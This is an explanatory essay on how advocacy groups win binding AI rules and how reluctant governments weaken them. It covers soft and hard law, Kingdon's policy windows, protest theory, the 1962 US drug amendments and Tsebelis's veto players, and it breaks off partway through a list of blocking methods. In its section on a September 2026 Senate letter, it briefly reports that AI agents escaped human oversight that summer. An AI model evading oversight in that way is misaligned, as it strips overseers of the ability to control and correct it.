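# How advocacy groups win binding AI rules and how reluctant states block them

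## What counts as a binding AI rule, and who campaigns for one?

A binding AI rule is a legal duty governing the development or use of artificial intelligence, and a court, regulator or treaty body can hold someone to it. Declarations, principles and voluntary commitments, which lawyers call soft law, carry no legal penalty. Since 2023 campaigners have asked governments for binding rules on advanced AI, especially frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

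The politics of AI rules changed considerably between 2023 and 2026. In 2023, OpenAI openly advocated licences for powerful models, the European Union hurried to fit generative systems into its draft AI Act, and governments gathered for a first AI safety summit, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS. By 2026, the US federal government was opposing state laws on frontier AI, and the summits had moved on to investment, sovereignty and adoption. Governments still adopted binding rules. The EU enacted its AI Act in 2024, California and New York followed with frontier AI laws in 2025, and Illinois approved one in 2026. Some of these laws are weaker than their earlier drafts, and an AI treaty that the Council of Europe adopted in 2024 was still not in force in October 2026.

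### Whom a rule binds, and what follows a breach

We can sort the instruments that governments and companies use by whom they bind and what happens when someone breaks them. These two tests simplify a scheme from international relations. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) scores a commitment on obligation (whether the law binds the actor), precision (how exactly the text defines the conduct) and delegation (whether third parties, such as courts or agencies, have authority to interpret and apply it). Each is a matter of degree. None of them measures how strict the content is, so a conference declaration can have the same substance as a treaty and still bind nobody.

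A statute usually scores high on all three. Abbott and colleagues give the example of an act of Congress that caps a pollutant. It binds US residents, its terms are plain, and courts and agencies can apply it. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, also fits this description. According to CSIS, the law covers models that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train and whose developer earned at least $500 million in the previous year.

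Under Article 288 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, an EU regulation is binding in its entirety and directly applicable in every member state (European Union, 2012). A directive binds each state only to a result and lets it choose the form and methods. The AI Act is a regulation, so its duties apply to companies without the 27 national parliaments having to pass their own laws.

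Under Article 26 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969*, a treaty between states binds its parties once it is in force. The Council of Europe (2026), a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, calls its framework convention the first legally binding international treaty on AI. To enter into force, the convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from the organisation's member states. In October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories and one ratification, the EU's. Signatories must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose, but the full duties apply only after ratification. Even then, the treaty's supervisory conference will not be a court or have the power to impose sanctions, as Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), an article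 from a Hungarian business news site, notes.

Executive orders are a more fragile kind of law. A president uses them to instruct the agencies under his authority, and a successor can cancel them without a vote in Congress. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) describes how President Joe Biden's 2023 order set policies for the government's own use of AI and told NIST, the federal standards agency, to write guidelines. President Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025. An order can also place no requirements on companies. The one that the White House released in June 2026 only set up a voluntary scheme under which companies may give the government early access to their models.

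Technical standards fall between hard and soft law. Nobody has to follow ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, unless a law or contract requires it. But legislators can give a standard legal force. Faveri and colleagues explain that under the AI Act, regulators will presume that a system built to the official European standards meets the Act's requirements. A company can legally ignore those standards, but it then has to prove its compliance some other way.

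A company that breaks a voluntary commitment risks only its reputation. Leading AI companies signed the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments in May 2024, and a tracker cited by CSIS later gave one of them, Anthropic, a B– and the other leading developers a C or worse. The bad grades carried no legal penalty. Companies can also choose whether to sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models, but the duties it spells out come from the AI Act.

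Declarations are the least binding of all. Faveri and colleagues count 62 signatories, not including the United States or the United Kingdom, to the statement that closed the Paris AI summit in February 2025. They find no follow-up mechanism or measurable benchmark in the statement, so it contains little that a signatory could violate.

### Six stages

A demand for a rule passes through six stages before it has any lasting effect, and campaigners can win or lose at each.

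| Stage | What a win looks like | What a loss looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda | A legislature, ministry or conference formally takes up the proposal | Officials never discuss it, or discuss only voluntary measures |
| Text | The draft keeps the duty, its scope and a means of enforcing it | Drafters delete the duty, make it optional or add a carve-out, a clause exempting some activity or actor |
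| Adoption | Legislators pass the law and the executive signs it, or states adopt the treaty | A vote fails, an executive vetoes, or the session runs out |
| Entry into force | The duty begins to apply on the planned date | Legislators postpone it, or too few states ratify |
| Enforcement | A regulator or court investigates, orders a change or imposes a penalty | Nobody checks, or the responsible body lacks staff or powers |
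| Survival | The rule outlasts new governments and attempts to amend it | Repeal, dilution, or displacement by a weaker law |

Policy windows, the short periods when policy change is more likely, matter most in the first three rows. Veto players, the actors whose agreement any change requires, can matter in all six.

Campaigners who succeed at one stage often lose ground at another. CSIS finds that the most demanding state bills failed, while modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. New York's RAISE Act, for example, originally required developers to have outside experts evaluate their models, but the requirement met fierce opposition and is not in the signed text. California legislators added a similar requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote, so developers there only have to disclose whether they used an outside auditor. Illinois kept the requirement.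 All three bills became law, but a count of enacted laws would miss that campaigners lost the audit requirement in two of them.

A bill can fail at the adoption stage through open rejection or by running out of time. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a much more demanding predecessor of SB 53, in September 2024. Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act lapsed when the parliamentary session ended, so no majority had to vote it down.

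Enforcement has its own row in the table because a rule can have full legal force and still change nothing. Abbott and colleagues leave compliance out of their definition of legalization so that it remains possible to ask whether legal form changes behaviour. Survival is last in the table but may not come last in time, because opponents can try to postpone or amend a law well before its duties apply.

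### Campaigners, companies and governments

The groups that ask for binding AI rules have different concerns. Some, including the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, worry most about catastrophe, such as people losing control of AI systems or AI helping someone build a weapon of mass destruction. Part of their work is checking whether companies keep their promises. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 index found that only three of seven firms reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks. Other groups put pressure on politicians during elections. In October 2026, Guardrails Action warned politicians to expect "active, mobilized opposition" if they would not commit to safety regulation, as Gold (2026) reported in *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates*.

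Digital-rights and consumer organisations, such as Public Knowledge and Consumer Reports, campaigned on privacy, unfair treatment and the power of large technology firms before they took up AI. Child-safety groups such as Common Sense Media concentrate on what chatbots do to young users. Labour groups care about hiring software, surveillance at work and lost jobs. New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 addresses their concern about hiring software by forbidding employers to use automated hiring tools that have not had an independent bias audit within the past year.

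The same company may support one clause of a regulation and oppose another. Anthropic published a transparency framework for legislators to use, which covers only the largest developers. OpenAI endorsed mandatory national safety requirements on 9 September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers’ safety warnings*. An OpenAI executive also endorsed a California law on independent AI auditors, but did so at about the time Newsom's office announced that he had signed it, so the endorsement is poor evidence that the company helped the law pass.

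Companies tend to object to audits, liability for what others do with their models, and anything that writes engineering choices into law. CSIS attributes their preference for light rules to a wish to keep decisions flexible and suited to each firm's products, and warns against mistaking it for indifference to safety. In Europe, companies argued that the audit provisions in the Code of Practice went beyond the AI Act's requirements. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chaired the working group on technical risk mitigation, replied that companies should not "grade their own homework".

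Governments write, enforce and resist the rules. A reluctant state is one that opposes a binding rule, or accepts it only if it changes little for that state. The label describes a position on a particular rule better than it describes a country, because the parts of a government often disagree. During the AI Act negotiations, representatives of the member states were reluctant to put any duties on frontier developers, while the strongest advocates of strict rules were in the European Parliament. FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* reported that in September 2026 ten members of the US House from both parties asked for legislation in the same week that the president called fears about AI a "hoax".

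### What the advocates ask for

A letter to the leaders of the US Senate, dated 16 September 2026 and published by ARI (2026), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, is a convenient specimen. Twenty organisations and five individuals signed it, at a time when senators were drafting a federal AI bill. The signatories pointed to that summer's incidents, in which AI agents had escaped human oversight, and to the accounts of whistleblowers. They made three demands:

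- The government, and not the companies, should set mandatory and enforceable safety standards for advanced AI.
- Evaluations of advanced models and of their development should be compulsory, and the auditors independent.
- Federal law should be a floor, leaving the states free to add stricter rules.

The last demand concerns preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Advocates fear a bargain in which Congress passes a weak national standard and overrides stronger state laws in return. Companies that operate in every state understandably want one set of duties instead of fifty, and CSIS thinks a federal framework modelled on state experience could provide that.

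In the terms of Abbott and colleagues, the signatories want strong obligation and strong delegation, and leave precision for later. They do not say which models count as advanced, which agency should write the standards or how large the penalties should be. This is a defensible way to legislate, since Abbott and colleagues observe that vague rules with a strong interpreter are a common and effective answer to uncertainty, and cite the Sherman Antitrust Act. But if the signatories won in Congress, the argument over the text would move to an agency, where companies would make their case again.

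Vagueness also helps a coalition hold together. The signatories include the Future of Life Institute, Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media and the Institute for Family Studies. The head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies extinction risk from AI, signed as an individual. All of them can agree that voluntary promises are not enough, that companies should not audit themselves and that state laws deserve protection. The letter contains no request for a pause in development or a power to shut models down. It presents its three demands as a minimum, so groups that want more could sign without giving anything up. It lists child safety on chatbots and whistleblower protection as further measures that deserve attention. No trade union signed, and the letter does not mention jobs.

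The conflicts appear when someone has to define the harm. According to CSIS's comparison, current US frontier bills define catastrophe by thresholds of 50 to 100 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. Such a law does nothing for someone denied a loan by a biased program. The European rules also cover large-scale manipulation and violations of fundamental rights, so digital rights campaigners may reasonably prefer them. Portfolio reports that some experts think talk of extinction is exaggerated and distracts from discriminatory algorithms, deepfakes and concentrated markets. Legislators have limited time, and after passing a bill that satisfies one part of the coalition, they may be unwilling to pass another.

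### Why a government may be reluctant

The most common reason for opposing binding rules is fear of losing innovation. US Vice President JD Vance told the Paris summit that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". This is a serious concern for smaller firms. Faveri and colleagues note that differing rules across borders favour large firms, which can afford to build a separate system for each legal regime. The concern is weaker for a law with high thresholds, such as SB 53. CSIS calculated that its criteria would in practice cover three models from two developers, based on public estimates of training compute as of May 2026. Developers often don't disclose those figures, so the true number may be higher, but the law does not cover start-ups.

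A government can also worry about rivals, even if it thinks the rule itself is sensible. If one country restrains its developers and a competitor does not, the first may bear the burden of the rule and get little of the safety. The Trump administration has built its AI policy around winning a race, particularly against China. Senate Majority Leader John Thune, however, said in September 2026 that Congress could guard against the gravest threats without harming the country's ability to stay ahead.

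Military freedom is different because a government can often protect it by negotiating an exemption and signing the rest of the treaty. The Council of Europe treaty exempts AI for national security, as The Loop's *What the Council of Europe’s new treaty tells us* stresses, and also allows exemptions for the private sector. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, expects the exemption of most private-sector activity to limit what the treaty can achieve. Defence ministries have reason to avoid legal limits on systems whose uses they cannot yet foresee and whose details they would not want to show inspectors.

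Some governments doubt the risk itself, as Trump did bluntly when he called it a "hoax". A more careful sceptic can argue that the predicted disasters have not occurred, that experts disagree about their likelihood, and that a rule written now may target the wrong thing. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 partly for the last of these reasons. He wrote that the bill regulated only the largest and most expensive models, and so could give the public a false sense of security while smaller ones proved as dangerous.

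A government may also acknowledge the risk but hold that existing law covers it. According to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), Trump said on 14 September 2026 that current authorities were adequate to regulate and prosecute technology companies. US laws on discrimination, consumer protection and product liability do apply to AI. However, most of them apply only after someone has been harmed, and the signatories of the Senate letter want AI examined before release.

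A government that is slow to ratify a treaty may still intend to do so. Ratification can require a parliamentary vote, consultation between ministries, a legal review and new domestic legislation, as Portfolio notes, whereas a minister can sign in an afternoon and get credit immediately. For the first year or two, outsiders can hardly distinguish a state that is working through these steps from one that never meant to ratify.

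## What opens a window for advocates?

Governments sometimes resist a rule for years and then accept it within a few weeks. Political scientists have several explanations for these sudden changes, most of them based on American politics in the second half of the twentieth century. They differ on what advocates should watch for and how much advocates can influence it.

### Kingdon's three streams

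The American political scientist John Kingdon noticed a pattern in how topics reached policymakers while studying federal health and transport policy, according to Maricopa Community Colleges' *Policy Streams and “Windows” of Opportunity*. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), he described three streams of activity that run largely independently of one another.

In the problem stream, officials come to see a condition as a problem that government should address. A worsening statistic, a disaster or complaints about an existing programme can persuade them. In the policy stream, specialists in agencies, universities, legislative staffs and interest groups work on proposals. Most proposals are dropped, and those that survive tend to be technically workable, affordable and acceptable to other specialists. The politics stream consists of elections, changes of administration,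 pressure from organised interests and the national mood.

A policy window is the short period in which the three coincide. Someone still has to join them, which Kingdon called coupling. He called the people who do this policy entrepreneurs, and they may be legislators, officials, lobbyists or academics. Power to Persuade's *Tips for policy success* includes a passage in which Kingdon wrote that they "lie in wait in and around government with their solutions at hand". He also compared them to surfers waiting for a big wave, which implies that their surroundings matter more than their skill.

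The streams can develop in any order, as Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) explain, and the solution often has to come first. Attention moves on quickly, so a campaign that starts drafting after a disaster will probably finish too late. EU legislators, for instance, already had a draft AI law before them when ChatGPT was released.

According to Cairney and Zahariadis, most windows for major change close before anyone uses them. Commons Library's *Assessing and opening policy windows*, a guide for campaigners, lists several reasons that go back to Kingdon. The problem may seem to have gone away, a crisis may pass, a key person may leave, or people may stop believing that anything will happen. A window can also close because nobody settles on a single alternative. Broad coalitions face this last risk. The signatories of the September 2026 Senate letter, for example, left the details open and so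 depended on someone else to have a text ready.

Kingdon set out to explain how an issue gets onto the agenda. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) treats the failure of many agenda items to become policy as a separate puzzle. Kingdon took his basic idea from the "garbage can" model of how organisations make decisions, in which problems and solutions drift about until they happen to meet. According to *The garbage can model*, a handbook chapter, this approach explains when an agenda changes better than it explains how or why.

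### Political opportunity structure

Kingdon's entrepreneurs mostly already have some access to government. Sociologists who study protest have been more interested in people without it. These sociologists use the term "political opportunity structure" for the features of a political system that make a campaign more or less likely to succeed.

*The Conditions of Protest Behavior in American Cities* (Eisinger, 1972) tested two hypotheses about these features, one that people protest most where local government is closed to them and the other that they protest most in cities with a mixture of open and closed institutions. Newspapers from 43 cities for May to October 1968 reported 120 protests against local government, and the pattern fitted the second hypothesis better. According to that hypothesis, people in repressive cities are afraid to protest, while people in very open ones have easier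 ways to get what they want. In a city that is just opening up, expectations rise faster than results.

Eisinger left riots out of his study, arguing that they responded to national forces and that a city's political structure could not predict them. But later reviewers, including Meyer (2004) in *Protest and Political Opportunities* and McAdam (1996) in *Conceptual origins, current problems, future direction*, describe it as a study of riots.

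Some opportunities hardly change from one decade to the next, such as the number of courts, legislative chambers and levels of government where campaigners can get a hearing. *Political Opportunity Structures and Political Protest* (Kitschelt, 1986) used such features to compare anti-nuclear movements in France, Sweden, the United States and West Germany. According to Meyer's summary, Kitschelt classified the four states by how open they were to demands and how able they were to carry out policy. Campaigners worked through institutions that were open to them and turned to confrontation where institutions were closed. The state's ability to carry out policy affected how much influence they had.

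Scholars look at changing conditions to explain why a campaign succeeds after ten years of failure, because stable features can explain only why it does better in one country than in another. McAdam's 1982 study of the US civil rights movement, which Meyer also reviews, emphasised the collapse of the southern cotton economy, black migration to northern cities and a decline in lynchings. These changes made organising less dangerous and black voters more valuable to politicians. The Supreme Court's 1954 ruling against school segregation then gave activists reason to think they could win.

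Tarrow (2016), in *Power in Movement*, lists four changes that matter most:

- new groups gain access to participation;
- political alignments shift, usually through elections;
- influential allies become available;
- divisions appear within the elite.

Tarrow gives the strikes of the 1930s as one example. Workers in France, the United States, Germany and Britain all faced unemployment, but the big strike waves came in France and the United States, where reforming governments had taken office and were reluctant to help employers suppress them. He concludes that the political opening mattered more than the depth of the workers' grievances. If the same holds for AI, growing public worry is a weaker sign that legislation is coming than a quarrel among the politicians or companies that had opposed it.

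But Tarrow is explaining why people mobilise, and they may do so at a bad time for changing the law, so a large demonstration is poor evidence that a window is open. Meyer found that US campaigners against nuclear weapons reached their largest audiences when government policy was most hostile and the usual routes to influence were closed. When a president welcomed their aims, visible activism declined.

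Meyer tabulates eleven studies that test the theory against rival explanations. Five support it, four do not and two are ambiguous. Only two of the eleven measured a policy result. In one, sympathetic allies helped homeless people's groups influence city policy. In the other, changing views of women's roles explained the adoption of women's suffrage better than formal political openings did. Kolb offers more direct evidence on policy in *Explaining the Political Outcomes of Social Movements*. He examined anti-nuclear movements in 18 wealthy countries before the 1986 Chernobyl accident and found that elite conflict, public opinion, political institutions and the viability of the movement's goal all affected the outcome. Which opportunities mattered depended on what the movement wanted. If the same is true of AI, conditions that favour a disclosure law may not help a group that wants a moratorium.

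### Shocks, long stability and outside allies

In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland studied one way a problem gets attention, the focusing event. He defined this as a sudden, fairly rare event that causes harm or reveals the possibility of greater harm. The harm falls on an identifiable place or group, and the public and policymakers learn of the event at almost the same time. He compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, partly by examining who testified to Congress afterwards and what they said.

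An event changes little unless people are prepared to use it. Earthquake scientists and engineers were organised as a profession and used each new earthquake to advance a set of proposals. No comparable lobby pushed for better hurricane preparation, though hurricanes were often more destructive. Congress had argued over oil-spill liability for more than a decade when the *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in 1989, and it passed the Oil Pollution Act the following year. The signatories of the 2026 Senate letter were trying to use that summer's AI agent incidents in the same way.

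Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones's *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993) borrows the term punctuated equilibrium from evolutionary biology to describe policies that barely change for decades and then change a great deal at once. Legislators can attend to only a few issues at a time, so they leave the rest to small groups of specialists, which may include an agency, a congressional committee and the industry concerned. Such a group keeps control as long as outsiders view its work favourably. Critics break this control by spreading a less favourable image and taking the issue to a new venue, such as a court or another committee, and each success draws in more critics. Opponents of American nuclear power did this by changing its reputation from cheap energy to dangerous technology and finding allies in the states and the courts.

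Baumgartner and Jones later looked for the same pattern in government budgets. If governments responded to many independent signals in proportion to their importance, annual changes in spending would roughly follow a bell curve. In fact, most changes are tiny and a few are enormous. Both are more common than in a bell curve, and moderate changes are less common. This supports the theory's description of policy as a whole, but campaigners can't use it to predict which year will bring an enormous change.

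When every domestic venue is closed, advocacy groups can recruit allies abroad, a process Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink called the boomerang pattern in *Activists Beyond Borders* (1998). A domestic group passes information to foreign organisations, these press their own governments or an international body, and the foreign governments put pressure on the state that ignored the group. Tarrow includes this pattern in his own theory by counting foreign advocacy organisations among the influential allies of human rights groups.

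Keck and Sikkink found that advocacy campaigns do best when they concern bodily harm to vulnerable people and someone is clearly responsible. The target must also care about its reputation or need something that outsiders can withhold, such as aid or trade. These conditions are hard for AI campaigners to meet, because harm from a future system has no victims yet and few foreign governments have much leverage over Washington or Beijing.

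The table sets the five theories side by side.

| Theory | When change should come | Who must act | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple streams | When a recognised problem, a ready proposal and favourable politics coincide | A policy entrepreneur who joins the three | Major laws regularly pass with no earlier proposal and nobody linking them to a problem |
| Political opportunity structure | When access widens, alignments shift, allies appear or elites split | Organised outsiders, usually with allies inside | Campaigns win as often without these openings as with them |
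| Focusing events | Soon after a sudden and visible harm | Groups that already have an explanation and a remedy | Serious disasters bring no more hearings or bills than quiet periods do |
| Punctuated equilibrium | Rarely, and then quickly, once an issue's image and venue change | Critics who take the issue away from its usual specialists | Policy adjusts steadily as the problem grows |
| Boomerang | After foreign governments or bodies apply pressure | Blocked domestic groups and their allies abroad | States that need nothing from outsiders give way as readily as states that do |

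### The drug amendments of 1962

A US drug law shows how each theory explains a different part of what happens. Under a 1938 act, a drug manufacturer had to satisfy the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new product was safe, but not that it worked. If the agency did not object within 60 days, it generally could no longer keep the drug off the market.

Senator Estes Kefauver, a Tennessee Democrat who chaired the antitrust subcommittee, opened hearings on the drug industry in December 1959. His main concern was high prices. His bill of April 1961 would have required companies to prove their drugs were effective and to license their patents to competitors after three years. The companies fought it, and the patent clauses had little support in the Judiciary Committee. In June 1962 administration officials and the staff of opposing senators agreed on a much weaker version without telling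 Kefauver.

Meanwhile thalidomide, a sedative that doctors also gave pregnant women for nausea, had caused severe limb defects in thousands of babies, most of them in Europe. Its West German maker withdrew it in November 1961. Americans had largely escaped because Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the FDA, had repeatedly asked the US applicant for more evidence, which kept the application from taking effect. On 15 July 1962 the *Washington Post* put her story on its front page, reportedly after a tip from Kefauver's staff. President Kennedy asked for a stronger bill, Congress passed one without a dissenting vote, and he signed it in October.

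The Kefauver-Harris Amendments required substantial evidence of a drug's effectiveness from well-controlled studies. The FDA now had to approve a drug before anyone could sell it, so a manufacturer could no longer go ahead just because the agency had not objected. Researchers had to get consent from people who took experimental drugs, with some exceptions, and the FDA gained powers over factories and prescription advertising. The law did not include compulsory patent licensing or any other direct control on prices.

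Kingdon's theory accounts for much of this. Kefauver had spent more than two years on hearings and drafts, so he had a text ready when the thalidomide disaster drew attention. He was also willing to attach it to a problem it had not addressed. The disaster concerned safety, which the 1938 act already covered, yet the best-known clause in the new law concerned effectiveness. The politics were favourable too, since no member of Congress wanted to go into the November elections having opposed safer medicines.

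Birkland's theory explains the sudden urgency but needs a qualification, because the urgency came only with the *Post* story, eight months after the German withdrawal. Helen Taussig, an American heart specialist, had investigated in Germany and warned Congress that spring, to little effect. The deformities drew a burst of attention only once there was a story with an American heroine and a narrow escape.

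The longer history resembles punctuated equilibrium. Congress passed the 1938 act after a poisonous medicine killed more than a hundred people, then left the basic drug approval system alone for 24 years. Kefauver had begun to damage the industry's image before thalidomide, and his antitrust subcommittee was a new venue for drug policy. Political opportunity structure is less useful here because no mass movement was demanding the bill, but it does draw attention to Kefauver as an ally who ran a subcommittee, and to the division between him and other senators in his party. The boomerang model does not fit because, although information crossed the Atlantic, no foreign government put pressure on Washington.

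An observer in August 1962 could not have used any of the theories to predict that the bill would keep its effectiveness requirement but lose its patent provisions. The most likely explanation is that thalidomide could justify stricter testing but had no obvious connection with prices, so the companies could defend their patents without seeming to defend dangerous drugs. A weaker bill was already moving through the committee before the scandal, so some drug law might have passed in 1962 anyway. If so, the window had more effect on how strong the law was than on whether it passed.

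The argument continued after the law took effect. In a discussion of AI policy, *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) describes how critics claimed for years that stricter review caused a "drug lag" that kept useful treatments from patients. The requirement to prove effectiveness has nevertheless survived.

### Recognising a window in advance

The events of 1962 are easy to explain in hindsight. A sceptic can object that scholars start with a law, look back for a crisis, an ally or an election, and call whatever they find a window. Since politics always contains some of these things, they will always find one.

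Meyer, who works within the opportunity tradition, takes the objection seriously. He warns that the theory can become a tautology if researchers infer opportunities from the mobilisation that followed. They also tend to add new kinds of opportunity without discarding old ones. Goodwin and Jasper, in *Caught in a Winding, Snarling Vine*, complain that scholars have stretched the concept to cover too many things and chosen cases that favour structural explanations.

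Meyer reports that Goodwin's team defined an opening in advance, then searched a hundred books on different movements for four things: wider access, divided elites, elite allies and less repression. Only 59 of the books showed at least one. The figure is rough, because coders often disagreed and some of the movements were artistic and made no political demands. But the movements with none of the four also included political campaigns. *Are Protestors Opportunists?* codes US AIDS activism in the 1980s as zero on all four and notes that a hostile Supreme Court decision set it off.

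Tarrow only partly solves the problem. It helps that he restricts opportunities to visible changes that bring success closer. But he also holds that people must perceive an opportunity before it can lead to mobilisation, and that they sometimes see opportunities that hardly exist. A researcher who accepts both points has to record conditions and perceptions separately, before the outcome is known.

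Answering the objection requires counting failures as well as victories. A researcher would choose the signs of a window beforehand and then sort every period into one of four groups: signs and a law, signs but no law, no signs but a law, and neither. Histories of famous victories mostly cover the first group. A sign helps predict laws only if they follow more often when it is present than when it is absent, and nobody can make that comparison from victories alone.

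The attempt to tighten US gun laws after the Sandy Hook shooting belongs to the second group. In December 2012, a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at the elementary school. The shooting was a focusing event, and the United States also had a president who wanted stricter gun laws, intense press coverage and a bipartisan proposal on background checks. The window was open on Kingdon's terms, but the proposal failed in the Senate in April 2013 because it won 54 votes and needed 60. Anyone who had also counted the votes needed would have been less confident that it would pass.

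At least four signs can be recorded with a date, before anyone knows the result:

- **A draft text in hand.** The record should include the sponsor, the sponsor's power to get a vote, and whether the draft contains a duty and a means of enforcing it. A list of principles does not count.
- **A change of government.** This covers new committee chairs and ministers as well as new presidents, along with what they promised before taking office.
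- **A legislative deadline.** The end of a session, an election or the expiry of an existing law can force a decision, though it can also kill a bill that is not ready.
- **Measured attention.** Researchers can count hearings and news articles each week and compare them with the previous year. They should decide in advance how large a rise matters.

Jenkins, Jacobs and Agnone (2003) have already made similar measurements for protest. In *Political Opportunities and African-American Protest, 1948–1997*, they used annual data, including whether different parties controlled the presidency and Congress, instead of judging opportunities after the fact. They found that divided government did create opportunities for protest. That result can't be assumed to hold for legislation, but the same method would work there.

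An observer using the four signs in 1962 could have predicted the outcome fairly well, but not completely. On 1 July the draft was fifteen months old, the president was fairly new, an election was approaching and attention was modest. Kefauver's opponents had just weakened his bill under those same conditions. By 1 August only the level of attention had changed, and the observer could reasonably have forecast a stronger law. But the observer would have had no basis for predicting the loss of the patent clauses, and might have forecast a law on background checks just as confidently in early 2013.

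### What the theories leave out

The theories best explain how an issue reaches the agenda and when a rule is adopted. They explain much less about the rule's text, as the drug amendments illustrate, and less still about whether the rule enters into force, is enforced and survives. Public attention has usually faded by those later stages. Companies and agencies that deal with a rule every day have more reason to stay involved than the public does, and a campaign that disbands after the signing leaves those stages to them.

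Separating an advocate's influence from the circumstances is also difficult. If a disaster would have produced the same law anyway, the advocate deserves little credit, but a single case can rarely show whether it would have. There is also no reliable rule for how long a window lasts. Kefauver had about three months after the *Post* story, whereas the oil-spill campaigners had well over a year after the *Exxon Valdez*.

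Finally, a window is open to advocates' opponents and to governments too. Tarrow calls political opportunities "fickle friends" because they pass easily from the people who first demanded change to their opponents or to the authorities. He gives the example of politicians who take up a popular cause and offer a milder version as their own. A government that dislikes strict AI rules can likewise pass a weak law when public concern is greatest, which makes a stronger law harder to get.

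## How can a government that objects stop or weaken a rule?

Advocates who have public attention and a finished draft may still need the consent of someone who dislikes the rule. The political scientist George Tsebelis called such an actor a veto player in *Decision Making in Political Systems* (1995), where he introduced the term to compare how easily political systems can change policy. In Greece only the parliament has to agree to a new law, while in the United States the House, the Senate and the president normally all have to agree. A treaty negotiation can have dozens of veto players.

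### How one state can hold back four

Tsebelis's theory in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (2000) starts from the status quo, the policy that stays in place if the actors don't agree on a new one. Each actor has an ideal policy and prefers whichever option is closer to it. The proposals that can defeat the status quo form its "winset". If the winset is empty, the policy can't change. The winset tends to shrink when there are more veto players or they disagree more.

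Suppose five states are negotiating how strictly to regulate AI companies, on a scale from 0 (no regulation) to 10 (very strict). The status quo is 2, and the states' ideal points are 3, 5, 6, 7 and 8, so all of them want stricter rules. Each state accepts any proposal at least as close to its ideal as the status quo is.

The state at 3 is one point away from the status quo, so it accepts anything from 2 to 4. The state at 5 is three points away and accepts anything from 2 to 8. The states at 6, 7 and 8 accept anything up to 10. The strictest possible rule therefore depends on how many states have to agree.

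| Decision rule | State that sets the limit | Strictest rule that can pass |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus of all five | The one at 3 | 4 |
| Four votes out of five | The one at 5 | 8 |
| Simple majority (three out of five) | The one at 6 | 10 |
| Consensus of four, if the state at 3 stays out | The one at 5 | 8 |

A simple majority can pass a 9, for example, because the states at 6, 7 and 8 all prefer it to the status quo of 2. They would be unlikely to propose it, since none of them wants anything above 8. Under consensus, four states that want at least a 5 have to settle for a 4, even though the state that holds them back also wants more than the status quo. If that state's ideal were 2 or lower, consensus would allow no increase.

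The other four can agree on an 8 if the state at 3 stays out, but their rule will not bind that state. Whether that is better than a weaker treaty that includes it depends on how much AI development takes place there. The two treaties can be compared roughly by multiplying the increase in strictness by the share of development covered. A 4 that binds all five states adds two points to all development, while an 8 that binds only four adds six points to their share. By this measure, the wider treaty is better only if the reluctant state has more than two-thirds of all development and actually joins. If the others weaken the text for its sake and it never joins, they give up four points of strictness without covering any more development.

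Whoever writes the proposal also has power. If the state at 3 can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer under consensus, it will propose a 3 and the others will accept, because even a 3 is better for them than a 2. If the state at 8 makes the offer, the result is a 4. Political scientists call the state making the offer the agenda setter. Adambrown.info's *Tsebelis Veto Players*, a set of notes on Tsebelis's 2002 book, describes this role.

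Adding members does not always make agreement harder. A sixth state with an ideal of 4 would change nothing under consensus, because it accepts everything that the state at 3 accepts. Tsebelis calls this absorption. So forty governments with similar views may reach agreement more easily than three with very different views.

Tsebelis gives the European Union as a real example. Governments in its Council of Ministers informally agreed to decide unanimously until the Single European Act of 1987 introduced qualified majority voting. The EU then passed hundreds of laws and completed its single market within five years. But the governments changed the voting rule because they wanted a single market, so the change doesn't fully explain these results.

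The five-state example leaves out a good deal. It assumes that:

- all the disagreement fits on one line from lax to strict;
- a state dislikes a rule that is two points too strict exactly as much as one that is two points too lax;
- states know their own ideals, vote accordingly and do not trade favours on other subjects;
- a state does not care who else joins;
- a state that accepts a rule goes on to apply it.

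The last two assumptions are especially doubtful for treaties. A government may accept a weaker text to bring in a powerful country, and it may sign a text it never ratifies.

The theory doesn't imply that vetoes are good or bad. Tsebelis points out that people who like the status quo also like the institutions that protect it. Veto players who block a new AI law today may also prevent its repeal if it later passes.

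### Ways to block a rule

A government with a veto seldom needs to use it, because other governments can predict what it will refuse. This section lists the methods available to a government without one, starting roughly with those where an outsider can most easily tell who is responsible.

1. An open veto. A government votes no or formally objects. One objection is enough under a consensus rule, such as the one in the UN talks on autonomous weapons, while opponents in the EU Council have to assemble a blocking minority.
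2. Choice of forum. A government takes the subject to a body where it has more influence. China, Russia and India stayed out of the Council of Europe's 2001 cybercrime convention, and states later began new negotiations at the UN, as ICT4Peace's *The first international treaty on AI governance* recounts. Federal preemption of state AI laws does something similar inside one country.
3. Control of the agenda. A government, or an official sympathetic to it, writes the first draft, decides what the meeting will discuss or keeps a proposal from reaching a vote.
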